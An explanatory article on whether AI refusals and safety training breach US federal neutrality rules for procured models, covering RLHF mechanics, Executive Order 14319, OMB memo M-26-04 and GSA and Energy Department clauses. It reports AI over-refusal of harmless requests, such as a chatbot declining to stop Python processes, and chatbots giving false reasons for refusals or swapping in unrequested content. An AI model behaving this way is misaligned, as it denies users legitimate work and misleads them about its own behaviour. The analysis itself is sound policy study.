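# Whether Harm Avoidance and Safety Training Count as Ideological Bias Under Neutrality Mandates

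## The federal neutrality rules and how safety training works

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and United States federal agencies use them to summarise reports, draft messages and help deliver benefits. Since July 2025, federal policy has required the models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. A government rule that an AI model must not favour a political or ideological side is called a neutrality mandate.

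Developers train their models to refuse some requests, in whole or in part. For example, many commercial models will decline to write a page of jokes about how stupid some ethnic group is, or will offer something else. Developers describe such refusals as preventing harm. Critics, including the Trump administration, see a social agenda in some of what developers build into their models. Whether such a refusal breaches the mandate depends on the wording of two federal documents and on which part of the product produced the refusal.

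### From predicting text to refusing a request

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers run enormous quantities of text, mostly from the web, through the model and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next piece of text well. The resulting model is not yet an assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave one such model the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Pretraining also does not distinguish questions the model should answer from those it should decline.

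The next stage, instruction tuning, uses the same prediction exercise on a much smaller set of questions and instructions, each followed by a good answer. The standard early account is OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained on roughly 13,000 prompts with full answers written by people.

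The next stage is human-feedback fine-tuning, which trains the model towards answers that human raters, or a model of their preferences, score higher. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts from best to worst. They used these rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. The language model then answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

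The link between rankings and scores is one formula. Write r(A) for the reward model's score of answer A. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference in scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

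A hypothetical example shows how a written guideline leads to a refusal. Ouyang and colleagues gave raters a page of instructions that listed "not denigrating members of certain groups" as an example of harmless behaviour. Suppose a prompt asks for jokes that portray an ethnic group as stupid. Answer A declines and offers jokes about something else, while answer B tells the jokes. Raters given the guideline pick A in 90 of 100 comparisons. The formula gives A a 0.9 probability of being preferred when its score exceeds B's by the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2, so the reward model might score A at 1.1 and B at −1.1.

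In the last step, the developers train the model to score higher, but they subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model so that it doesn't learn to produce nonsense that happens to score well. A number β sets the size of the penalty. If A and B were the only possible answers and training ran to its ideal end point, the odds of A against B would grow by a factor of e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their scores. Suppose the model declined this prompt 10% of the time before this step, which is odds of 1 to 9. With β at 1, the factor is 9, the odds become even, and the model declines half the time. With β at 0.5, the factor is 81 and it declines nine times in ten. Ouyang and colleagues set β at 0.02, for which the same calculation gives refusal practically every time, though no real training run reaches that end point.

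The finished model does not contain the guideline. The raters passed on only a gap of 2.2, which would have been the same if they had picked A out of good manners, party loyalty or fear of losing the contract. Because the weights don't record reasons, finding out why a model refuses requires looking at the instructions and the data.

The reward model also scores answers to requests that no rater ever saw. Suppose a member of the same ethnic group asks for some self-mocking jokes for a wedding speech, a harmless request that the model previously declined 1% of the time. Suppose also that, because this request resembles the first prompt, the reward model scores refusal 1.1 higher than compliance, half the gap for the first prompt. With β at 0.5, the odds of refusal rise from 1 to 99 to 1 to 11, so the model now refuses one such request in twelve. This is over-refusal, the refusal of a request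 that the developer's own policy would allow. Ouyang and colleagues warned in 2022 that models trained to refuse might over-generalise and reject innocuous instructions.

Their own model fits the example imperfectly. The contractors who produced its training data were told to put helpfulness first. Harmlessness and truthfulness took priority only in the final evaluations, and the line about denigration comes from the instructions for those evaluations. The team was still looking into training a model to refuse. By the time of the later chat models, according to Lambert, human-feedback training was central to how a model distinguished safe requests from unsafe ones.

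Two details of the 2022 work still bear on the neutrality question. First, OpenAI chose its raters partly by how closely their flagging of sensitive speech matched the researchers' own, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the result reflected the preferences of a specific group of people, mostly those raters and researchers. Even these selected raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Second, the raters' form had a yes-or-no box for "Denigrates a protected class" and separate boxes for "Expresses opinion" and "Expresses moral judgment", so OpenAI, at least, recorded demeaning content separately from opinion.

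Training recipes have grown since then, and Lambert describes the leading models of 2026 as products of many rounds of training. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million example answers and about a million preference pairs, followed by practice on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Some newer recipes train several specialist models and merge their skills into one. Developers have also moved from human data towards synthetic data, including feedback from other models. Safety training is whatever part of this process teaches the model to avoid output its developer considers harmful, and it still uses the mechanism in the joke example.

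### Four places where safety behaviour can sit

In 2023 someone asked Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, how to kill all the Python processes on a server, a routine way to stop running programs. The model apologised and said it should not give recommendations about harming processes. A user cannot tell from the apology alone whether the model's training caused it. Lambert cautions against blaming training too quickly, because settings such as the system prompt also shape answers like this one.

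Safety training changes a model's weights, so every copy of the model has the resulting behaviour. The weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can find that behaviour by reading them. Changing it takes more training, and Lambert notes that heavily fine-tuned models can be much harder to change.

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. It may supply the date, tell the model to adopt a persona, or forbid a topic. Whoever controls it can rewrite it in minutes without changing the model's weights. Vendors commonly let a customer write one layer of these instructions but keep control of a higher layer that the customer may never see.

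A content filter, such as Llama Guard or WildGuard, is separate software that blocks a prompt or an answer without changing the model. If the filter blocks a prompt, the main model never processes it, so the refusal comes from the filter and does not show how the main model would have answered.

The usage policy is the vendor's written rules on what customers may do with the model. It has no effect on any single answer. A model may comply with a request that the policy forbids, and the vendor can then act against the customer, for instance by closing the account.

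An agency might want a few hundred abusive messages about immigrants to train a tool that detects abuse. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that toxic text could do harm in a public chatbot but help build a better toxicity detector. They stopped asking raters whether an output was "potentially harmful" because raters had to guess too much about how it would be used. If the agency's model refuses because of its system prompt, someone can edit the prompt. If a filter blocks the request, someone can change a setting, provided the vendor allows it. If the refusal comes from the model's weights, the agency needs a retrained or different model. If the usage policy prohibits the request, the model may be able to do the job, but the agency still needs the vendor's permission. A government demand to remove "bias" from a product therefore means something different in each case.

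### Executive Order 14319

President Donald Trump signed the order on 23 July 2025, and the Federal Register published it as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It covers purchases by federal agencies: the executive and military departments, independent establishments and wholly owned government corporations. It does not regulate sales to anyone else, and according to its preamble, the federal government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private marketplace.

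Agency heads may buy only models developed in line with two Unbiased AI Principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

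The exception for judgments in plain view matters in practice. Trump directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and purchasing, to write guidance within 120 days that would let vendors meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. The guidance also had to allow for technical limitations, give vendors latitude in how they comply, and avoid requiring disclosure of model weights where practicable. A vendor may therefore be able to comply by publishing a contestable judgment instead of retraining its model.

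Each new contract for a language model must require compliance with the principles and make the vendor pay decommissioning costs if the agency terminates the contract for noncompliance after allowing a reasonable time to fix the fault. The order does not specify an amount, but for a model built into a dozen internal systems, the costs could presumably exceed the price of the licence. xAI, for example, agreed in September 2025 to supply its model Grok for 42 cents per agency. Agencies must also revise existing contracts to the extent practicable and consistent with their terms. Only the government can enforce the order, because it gives private parties no right to sue under it.

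### Memorandum M-26-04

OMB director Russell Vought issued the guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the 120-day deadline. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) directs agencies to write compliance with the principles into every new solicitation or order for a language model. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies and include a way for staff to report outputs that violate the principles. Where practicable, agencies should also amend existing contracts, at the latest before exercising an option to extend them. The memorandum lapses after two years, in December 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise, while the order has no end date.

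National security systems are exempt, although Vought encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. The requirements also do not cover AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administrative work, or models under free open-source licences, although agencies should still check those models before use.

Most of the memorandum concerns paperwork. Every vendor must supply four things:

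- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary of training, known risks and test scores;
- resources that help users get the best from the product;
- a channel for feedback on outputs that violate the principles.

An agency that wants more assurance may also ask what the developer did during training that affects factual accuracy, what the system prompts contain, which outputs the filters restrict, and how the model did on tests for bias, such as paired prompts on political topics. It may ask about work done outside the United States, changes made to satisfy a foreign regulator, and anything a reseller has added. Vought named public-facing models as possible candidates for this extra scrutiny, and said neutrality will probably matter less than truth-seeking in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

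Set against the four places where safety behaviour can sit, the disclosure rules are uneven:

| Where the behaviour sits | What an agency can obtain | Status under M-26-04 |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The policy itself | Every vendor must supply it |
| Trained weights | A card summarising training, risks and test scores; further detail on training | Card required, detail on request; agencies should avoid demanding the weights |
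| System prompt | Instructions on how the model should respond, especially where information is incomplete or open to interpretation | On request |
| Content filter | The types of output it restricts | On request |

An agency always receives the usage policy, which does not directly affect the model's answers, and a card that summarises how the model was trained. It may have to ask to see the instructions and filters that can trigger a refusal when a user makes a request.

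How much force these rules have is debatable. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* calls the guidance relatively limited, since it rules out no particular model and mainly requires vendors to disclose information. Hickok's *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) is more critical, objecting that vendors evaluate themselves, that no standard sets how detailed a model card must be, and that the soft wording on existing contracts spares the large developers who already had them. The objection to self-evaluation seems right, and it matters particularly for refusals. If a vendor describes its own safety training, the agency's main evidence that a refusal exists to prevent harm will be the vendor's own account. But the rules go beyond disclosure, since Vought told agencies to make the relevant requirements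 material to eligibility and payment so that they can terminate for default if a vendor won't correct a problem.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, contains a contract clause that bars a model's default answers from promoting or disadvantaging any party, ideology or viewpoint. The contractor must test for bias and give written notice before it changes safety policies or content-moderation settings in ways likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety. If the contractor fails to fix a breach in time, the department may withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or terminate the contract, though the clause does not mention decommissioning costs. The contractor must also let users report harmful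 outputs as well as biased ones, and let the department monitor the model's safety safeguards. The department evidently expects its models to have safeguards, but it has not told contractors what to do when a safeguard disadvantages a viewpoint.

Both the order and the memorandum remain in force. On 20 October 2026, the Pentagon issued guidance for carrying them out (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A few weeks earlier, the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, had issued an AI contract clause (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

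Neither Trump's order nor M-26-04 settles the case of the ethnic jokes. The only refusal that the order complains of is a model's refusal to make images celebrating the achievements of white people when it did so for other races. The only refusal in M-26-04 is a vendor's refusal to take corrective action. A model that declines to demean any group resembles neither. A contracting officer could treat its refusal as an ordinary safety feature, of the kind that filter disclosures and model cards describe, or as an ideological judgment that the developer intentionally encoded.

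## What the order counts as an ideological judgment

Trump's order defines only "agency," "agency head," "LLM" (large language model), and "national security system," not "ideological judgment." A contracting officer deciding whether a refusal expresses such a judgment can look at the wording of the neutrality principle, the order's statement of purpose, and the three incidents Trump gave as examples.

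### The five elements of the neutrality principle

The principle has two sentences. The first requires models to be neutral tools that favour no party and do not "manipulate" their answers to suit "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Under the second, as published in the Federal Register, "Developers shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into an LLM's outputs" unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them. A developer breaches the second rule only if five conditions are met: it acted intentionally, it encoded something, that thing was a partisan or ideological judgment, the judgment affected outputs, and the exception doesn't apply.

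Intention may be the hardest of these to apply to safety training. Lawfare's *Evaluating the “Woke AI” Executive Order* takes the word "intentionally" as a sign that the order is not concerned with values that emerge from pretraining data. Human-feedback fine-tuning is less clear, because developers write the raters' guidelines on purpose but don't choose every answer that results. In the earlier joke example, the developer meant the model to decline jokes about a supposedly stupid ethnic group, but not to decline one in twelve requests for self-mocking wedding jokes. A developer who does intend a refusal may regard it as ordinary decency rather than ideology. If the developer's own view of its motives decided the matter, hardly anyone would breach the principle, but if an official could infer an ideological motive from the refusal alone, the word "intentionally" would have almost no effect.

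It is easier to tell what counts as encoding. Training a model's weights and writing its system prompt both seem to qualify. A content filter doesn't change the model, but it does determine what the user receives, and OMB's guidance lets agencies ask about filters when they check a product against the principles. A usage policy encodes nothing until someone trains a model on it or writes it into a prompt. The judgment must also affect the model's outputs, which excludes many things, such as a vendor's diversity policy for hiring engineers. A refusal meets this requirement because the text declining the request is an output.

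That leaves the judgment. The purpose section lists what DEI includes "in the AI context":

- suppressing or distorting factual information about race or sex;
- manipulating racial or sexual representation in outputs;
- incorporating concepts like critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism;
- discriminating on the basis of race or sex.

A model could suppress facts or discriminate in the service of any politics, and people of most political views would object. The list of concepts, however, consists of ideas associated with the left, with no matching list from the right. A purpose section ordinarily explains a rule without adding duties to it, but officials looking for examples of an ideological judgment will find few outside that section.

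In OMB's memorandum M-26-04, Vought copied the order's neutrality principle almost word for word but ended the first sentence at "ideological dogmas", dropping "such as DEI". DEI was only an example in the original wording, so a model slanted towards a right-wing dogma would have breached that too. The omission therefore changes the tone more than the rule. The memorandum also can't amend the order, since it exists to carry it out. M-26-04 names no particular dogma, whereas the White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), had named DEI as a driver of ideological bias some months earlier.

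The lack of a definition gives officials wide discretion. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, raised this objection in August with three other organisations when commenting on a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration. The draft would have let the government test models against its own benchmarks for neutrality, a standard that nobody had defined. Whether the wording is too vague to be constitutional is a separate question. Officials can also treat a matter of judgment as a matter of fact. Brookings recounts that Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had ranked Trump last of five presidents on antisemitism. The prompt had asked for a judgment, a ranking from best to worst, but Bailey's office accused the companies of appearing to disregard "objective historical facts".

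Individual departments can also change the elements. The Department of Energy's clause on default answers applies whether or not anyone intended the slant, and it allows a slanted answer only if the user explicitly asked for a particular perspective. The definitions in the department's letter repeat the order's exception for readily accessible judgments, but the clause that binds the contractor omits it. A vendor could therefore satisfy the order by disclosing a judgment and still break its contract with the department.

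### The three incidents

All three of Trump's examples seem to come from Google's chatbot Gemini in February 2024, seventeen months before he signed the order, though he doesn't name any company in it.

The order's best-known example is a set of pictures that changed the race or sex of Vikings, America's Founding Fathers and the Pope. According to the order, the model did this because its developer had trained it to put DEI requirements ahead of accuracy. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned Gemini's image feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world and someone asking for a picture of football players probably wants more than one ethnicity. The tuning failed to allow for cases that clearly should not show a range. Three weeks after launching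 the feature, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

The two accounts agree that Google deliberately tuned for variety but differ on whether it accepted historical errors as a consequence. According to Raghavan, Google intended the general preference for variety, for commercial reasons, but not the Viking pictures. The White House apparently considers that kind of intention enough for a breach, unless Trump meant the example only to illustrate a problem.

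The order's next incident, and its only refusal, involves a model that would celebrate the achievements of other races but not those of white people. Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* describes tests that match this closely. Gemini declined to show a picture of a white person, saying that the request reinforced harmful stereotypes. It also declined to show a picture of a Black person, but offered images celebrating Black people's achievements and then showed Maya Angelou, Thurgood Marshall, Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey. It agreed to show images celebrating the achievements of Native Americans and Asians, but was "hesitant" to do the same for white people, explaining that the media had historically favoured them and that focusing on them risked "perpetuating that imbalance".

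That explanation is closer to an ideological judgment than anything else in the three incidents, because it gives correcting a past wrong as the reason for treating requests about one group differently. But Raghavan attributed the refusals to a model that had become far more cautious than Google intended, and wrote that Google did not want Gemini to refuse to create images of any particular group. Gemini's stated reason doesn't disprove his account, because a language model generates plausible explanations the same way it generates any other text, and they may not describe what happened in training.

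Gemini was not alone. In Fox Business' *Racial bias in artificial intelligence*, testers gave the same prompts to four chatbots. Asked for a picture celebrating white people's achievements, Microsoft's Copilot called the prompt too vague, though it had made such pictures for other races. ChatGPT produced planets, books, cameras and a large DNA helix, but no people. Meta AI made the picture for every group but declined to list the achievements of any race. Trump's complaint would not cover that refusal, because he objected to unequal treatment.

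In the third incident, a user asked Gemini whether it would be acceptable to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Gemini answered that one should not, according to the response reproduced in The Week's *Elon Musk slams Google over Gemini AI's answer on misgendering Caitlyn Jenner* (2024). This was a bad answer to a moral question rather than a refusal or a false statement of fact, and Musk blamed Gemini's makers for it. But the Daily Dot reported that Grok, the chatbot Musk promotes as anti-woke, gave one user a nearly identical answer, while other users got more nuanced ones. Musk's company is unlikely to have intended that. Both models had probably learned from similar text that misgendering is wrong, and then applied the rule even when breaking it would prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

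Google's leadership accepted part of the criticism. A news report in the AI Incident Database quotes a memo to staff in which Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company, wrote that some of Gemini's responses had "shown bias" and called this completely unacceptable. He conceded a biased effect, but the order's text requires more than that. The New Republic's *AI Doesn’t Spout MAGA Propaganda. No Wonder Donald Trump Hates It* reports that the specific faults were gone when it tried several chatbots after Trump signed the order, with no Black Vikings and no repeat of the misgendering answer.

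These incidents are better evidence of what the White House objected to than of what a contract forbids. The order defines an LLM by its natural-language responses, but two of the three incidents concern pictures, which Gemini made with a separate image model called Imagen 2. OMB's guidance tells agencies to apply its documentation requirements to image generators only where practicable.

### Six hard cases

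A model that refuses to write slurs against any ethnic, religious or political group follows a viewpoint-neutral rule, meaning one that applies equally whichever side or group the content favours or attacks. This is the easiest of the six cases for a vendor because no group fares better than another, unlike in the case of the refused celebration of white people. An argument that the rule is biased has to start from the vendor's definition of a slur. If the definition includes deliberately calling a transgender woman "he", the vendor has taken a side on one of the concepts named in the purpose section, and a conservative user could reasonably call the whole rule slanted. That user would have little to complain about if the definition covered only words that nearly everyone recognises as abuse.

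A model that jokes about stupid men but declines the same jokes about stupid women is much harder to defend. The order's purpose section lists discrimination on the basis of sex, and Trump drew this kind of comparison. The vendor could reply that jokes about women do more damage because of the history behind them. Many people believe that, but it is a contested judgment about society, so giving it as the reason would largely concede that the difference in treatment is ideological.

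The better defence is that nobody intended the difference. Such differences have appeared without evidence of intent. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models simulated profiles of people with various political views and counted refusals. Two of Meta's Llama models refused conservative-coded profiles more often than liberal-coded ones, in one model 1.6 times as often. The result establishes an effect but not its cause. Under the Pentagon's October guidance, a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice of an apparent violation, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. A vendor that receives such a notice and leaves the jokes unchanged will find it harder to call the difference an accident.

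When a model refuses a user's request for arrest figures by race, treating all races alike does not help the vendor. Withholding the figures for every race still suppresses factual information about race, the first item in the purpose section's list. Arrest counts are an imperfect measure of who commits crimes, and the truth-seeking principle requires a model to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete, which is a reason to give the figures with a caveat. The refusal is defensible if the model has no reliable figures and says so. Otherwise, of the six cases, this is the one where ordinary caution looks most like a breach.

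Explaining systemic racism to a user who asks about it should be safe, even though the purpose section names the concept, because a truthful answer to a question about an idea has to describe the idea. A hostile official could argue that a model able to explain systemic racism falls under the phrase "incorporation of concepts", but that reading can't be right, because it would also stop a model from describing what the order itself opposes. A harder case is a user who asks why two racial groups differ in average wealth. A model that presents systemic racism as the settled and only cause has supplied a disputed theory that the user didn't ask for, but a developer who trains the model never to mention the theory has made a judgment too. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (Dunivin, Han and Bollenbacher, 2026) argues that a model has no neutral default in such matters. Its example is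 a model helping to interpret a child's behaviour. Because a child's sex affects how adults read signs of autism or attention disorders, leaving it out may repeat existing under-diagnosis. The argument is persuasive for medicine. For the wealth question, the sensible course is to set out the competing explanations and the evidence for each.

A user might ask how many immigrants a state's prisons hold, and the model might give the number and then add a sentence about not stereotyping immigrants. The model has suppressed nothing, but the user didn't ask for moral guidance, and the Department of Energy clause specifically forbids intentional partisan framing in answers to generic informational questions. Much depends on what the extra sentence contains. Unlike a reminder to be kind, a note that the state counts only people whose status it has checked helps the user understand the number, and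 the truth-seeking principle may even require it. It would also matter whether the model adds similar reminders to answers about police officers or evangelical Christians. Fox's testers found this kind of unevenness in ChatGPT, which called Black people's achievements uniquely "remarkable" in the face of discrimination and described other groups' achievements in blander terms.

The last case is a request for a leaflet recruiting people to a violent extremist group. Most officials would presumably be alarmed by a model that wrote it. Read literally, however, the Department of Energy clause protects "any" ideology from disadvantage, which includes white supremacism and revolutionary communism. The vendor's best answer is that its rule concerns violence, because the model declines to recruit for any group that kills people, whatever the cause, and will still explain what each group believes.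 That answer fails if the rule relies on a list of "extremist" movements that differ from unlisted ones mainly in their opinions, because deciding which opinions are unacceptable can fairly be called an ideological judgment.

### Whether a refusal can be untruthful

The truth-seeking principle requires models to be truthful "in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". Many refusals contain no factual claim that could be false. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study that classifies refusals, collected 144 bare refusals from OpenAI's GPT-4o and found 72% of them identical: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." The word "can't" is arguably inaccurate, since the model could assist, but the sentence tells the user nothing false about the world.

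Refusals that give reasons are more open to challenge under the order. When Fox's testers asked Meta AI for a picture of a white person, it said it could not generate images, then generated images of people of other races. One user's screenshot showed Gemini declining to draw a white family, saying it could not make images that specify race, and drawing a Black family shortly afterward. Both explanations were false statements about the product. Substituting other content for what the user requested can be worse. When asked for the achievements of white people, Gemini gave a list in which half the people were not white, including Nelson Mandela and Mahatma Gandhi. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, newer models vary their refusals more and give a rationale more often. Such refusals are more useful to the person asking, but they also give an official more text to find fault with.

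It is harder to say whether a bare refusal can breach the principle. The vendor's argument is that being truthful means not saying false things, and that a witness who declines to answer has not lied. But the principle also requires models to prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and a model that won't discuss well-documented facts does neither. The purpose section treats suppressing facts as a separate fault from distorting them. Selective silence can also mislead. A model that gives crime figures for some groups but withholds them for others leaves the user with a false picture, even if everything it says is true.

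The most defensible position is that a refusal can breach the truth-seeking principle only when the user wanted facts or analysis. Refusing to provide arrest figures might be a breach, but refusing to write slurs, jokes or a recruitment leaflet can't be, because those requests seek neither. Most hate-speech refusals therefore fall under the neutrality principle alone.

### Whether publishing a policy is enough

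A vendor could try to avoid the argument by publishing its hate-speech policy. The principle permits judgments that are "readily accessible to the end user", and the order lets vendors meet its transparency requirement by disclosing documents. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, concluded in The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) that the order "doesn’t even prohibit an ideological agenda" and only makes developers disclose their intentional methods of steering a model.

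Chilson's reading fits the sentence about developers well, but it fits the sentence about neutral tools less well because that sentence has no exception for disclosure. A vendor could plausibly answer that the sentence forbids only models that "manipulate" responses, and that manipulation usually implies concealment. An official who disliked the policy could still cite the sentence's wording.

The order is better read as requiring that the user be able to find out that the developer built the judgment in. Showing the judgment in the answer can't be enough, because Gemini's answers openly stated its reason for not celebrating white people and its view on misgendering, and that reading would excuse two of the order's three examples. A published policy could inform the user, but only about the judgments it contains. If the policy states that the model will not write demeaning jokes about any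 ethnic group, anyone can read that choice and disagree with it. If the model then declines jokes about women but tells them about men, the policy has disclosed a neutral rule but not the uneven one the model applies.

Access is also a practical problem because the vendor gives its documents to the agency that buys the model, while the end user may be someone asking a benefits chatbot about a late payment. M-26-04 doesn't require the agency to show members of the public which judgments shape the answers. A link beside the chat window would probably give them enough access, but a policy in the contract file would not.

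M-26-04 comes closest to addressing refusals in one short item, which lets an agency that wants enhanced transparency ask for "the type of outputs restricted via content moderation and safety filters". Vought wrote that such requests should focus on actions directly relevant to the principles, so OMB must think that a filter can affect truthfulness or neutrality. But he did not class restriction as a violation, and elsewhere he listed customisable filters among the governance tools that an agency may ask about. The item therefore supports the view that safety restrictions are a normal feature that vendors should be ready to explain.

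However, it is a weak test. A vendor can answer "hate speech", which is a type of output, without revealing how the filter defines hate speech or how often it blocks jokes about each group. The answer would be the same whether the filter refuses slurs against any group or refuses jokes about only some groups. A reseller may be unable to give even that answer, and the Pentagon's guidance, as Harper reported, accepts that firms further from the original developer will usually have less information.

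Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) conclude in *Prompt Governance?* that readers can't reliably infer a developer's intent or predict a model's behaviour from a disclosed system prompt. They reviewed 287 papers on system prompts and found contradictory claims about what the prompts achieve. Some studies found that stating values explicitly in a prompt reduced unsafe outputs or bias. Others found that models stopped following instructions in long conversations, followed lower-priority instructions over higher-priority ones, or behaved differently when someone reordered the rules.

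Neumann and colleagues also used the order and M-26-04 as a case study. The memorandum mentions system prompts under training activities, customer controls and third-party changes, but not under model evaluations. They think this omission reflects an unstated assumption that reading the prompt is enough. They warn of a "compliance illusion", in which a vendor satisfies the paperwork requirements with carefully drafted instructions but the model behaves differently. Several companies may also have added instructions that the others can't see, and any of them can change its instructions after the agency has read them.

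The criticism seems right, and safety training strengthens it, because so much of a model's refusal behaviour comes from its weights. If a vendor discloses a system prompt with the line "treat all groups equally", the line is evidence of what the vendor wanted and might help it argue that any unequal refusal was unintended. It would not show whether the model still declines jokes about women and tells them about men. Neumann and colleagues recommend that vendors record each version of a prompt and that agencies read it alongside tests of the model's behaviour. In this example, the test would be to request both kinds of joke and compare the answers.

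## Refusals treated as vendor policy in government contracts

A refusal that treats every group alike can satisfy the neutrality principle and still leave a government user without an answer. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a rule whose draft clause would have covered such refusals by forbidding a model to refuse because of the vendor's own policies, whatever those policies concerned. An official would have had to decide only whether a refusal rested on a rule the vendor was free to choose, not whether it was ideological.

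The two tests can give different results. An even-handed refusal to write slurs probably meets the neutrality principle, but it would have broken GSA's ban because the vendor chose that rule. If a model jokes about men but not women because of an accident of training, the ban might not have covered it, since no policy requires that behavior.

GSA rewrote the clause twice before it took effect in October, and one example shows how much it changed. Suppose an analyst at a federal agency pastes 300 posts from left- and right-wing extremist forums into a model and asks for a summary of the slogans, including what each one means and which groups use it. The model refuses to help with extremist content. The request is lawful and is for facts and analysis, and the refusal doesn't favour either side.

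### The March draft and discretionary policies

GSA published its first draft of clause 552.239-7001, for use in its contracts for AI capabilities, on 6 March 2026. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026) includes the ban on refusals in the licence that the vendor grants. The vendor would let the government use the system "for any lawful Government purpose", and the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or a service provider. The draft states that this does not require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights.

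The draft defines a dozen terms but not "discretionary policies", as Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* (2026) pointed out. Since the ban sits beside a licence for any lawful purpose, the phrase most likely meant any restriction that the law doesn't require. That would include a refusal to summarise extremist slogans, and most of safety training, but not a refusal to make sexual images of children, which criminal law requires. On a narrower reading, the phrase covered only the vendor's written usage policy. That fits the word "policies" better, but it would have made the ban largely redundant, because another paragraph already made the clause prevail over any conflicting vendor policy.

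What the analyst could have demanded depends on where the refusal came from. If it came from a content filter or a system prompt, the ban would have applied in full, since the vendor can change either without retraining. If it came from the model's weights, the first sentence of the ban seems to prohibit it, but the second excuses the vendor from the most direct way of removing it.

Four advocacy groups called the two sentences contradictory in their joint comments to GSA. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026) predicted that vendors would have to provide outputs regardless of risk without knowing how to meet the obligation technically. In a separate statement, EFF (2026) described the obligation more bluntly, saying that a company must disable any guardrails that might stop the model from responding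 to a government request.

EFF's reading is right for filters but too strong for trained refusals. The two sentences can be reconciled if the second limits the remedy, so that the vendor removes whatever it can without retraining and the agency tolerates the rest. But the vendor still wouldn't know whether a trained refusal was a breach it didn't have to fix or no breach at all. GSA might also have expected the vendor to try other measures that don't change any weights, such as adding a system prompt stating that government analysts may study extremist material, or switching to a more permissive model it already had.

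The words "based on" create a further difficulty. Suppose the vendor's usage policy expressly allows research on extremism, and the model refuses only because the posts resemble propaganda that raters marked down during training. This over-refusal contradicts the vendor's policy, so it is hard to say that it is based on one. Read literally, the ban would have applied more strongly to filters that a vendor had set up deliberately and could adjust quickly than to mistaken refusals embedded in the weights, which may frustrate analysts most.

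It would also have given a company determined to keep a safeguard a reason to train it into the model, where the draft required no change, instead of putting it in a filter that an agency could inspect and configure. Ward & Berry made the related point that vendors can't cleanly separate trained safety mechanisms from the rest of a model or disable them without materially changing how it works.

### Safeguards that the same draft assumed

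Elsewhere in the draft, GSA expected models to have safeguards. Contractors had to notify the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially "decreases safety guardrails or behavioral constraints" affecting lawful use or the quality of outputs. They also had to keep improving their detection of "illegal or prohibited content". The government could test the system at any time for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content".

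These provisions can conflict with the ban. If the vendor turns off its extremism filter so that the analyst can have the summary, it has weakened a guardrail and may have to notify the government within the week. If the government then runs a safety test and finds that the model will also write recruitment leaflets without the filter, it may suspend use of the system until the vendor fixes the problem, most simply by turning the filter back on.

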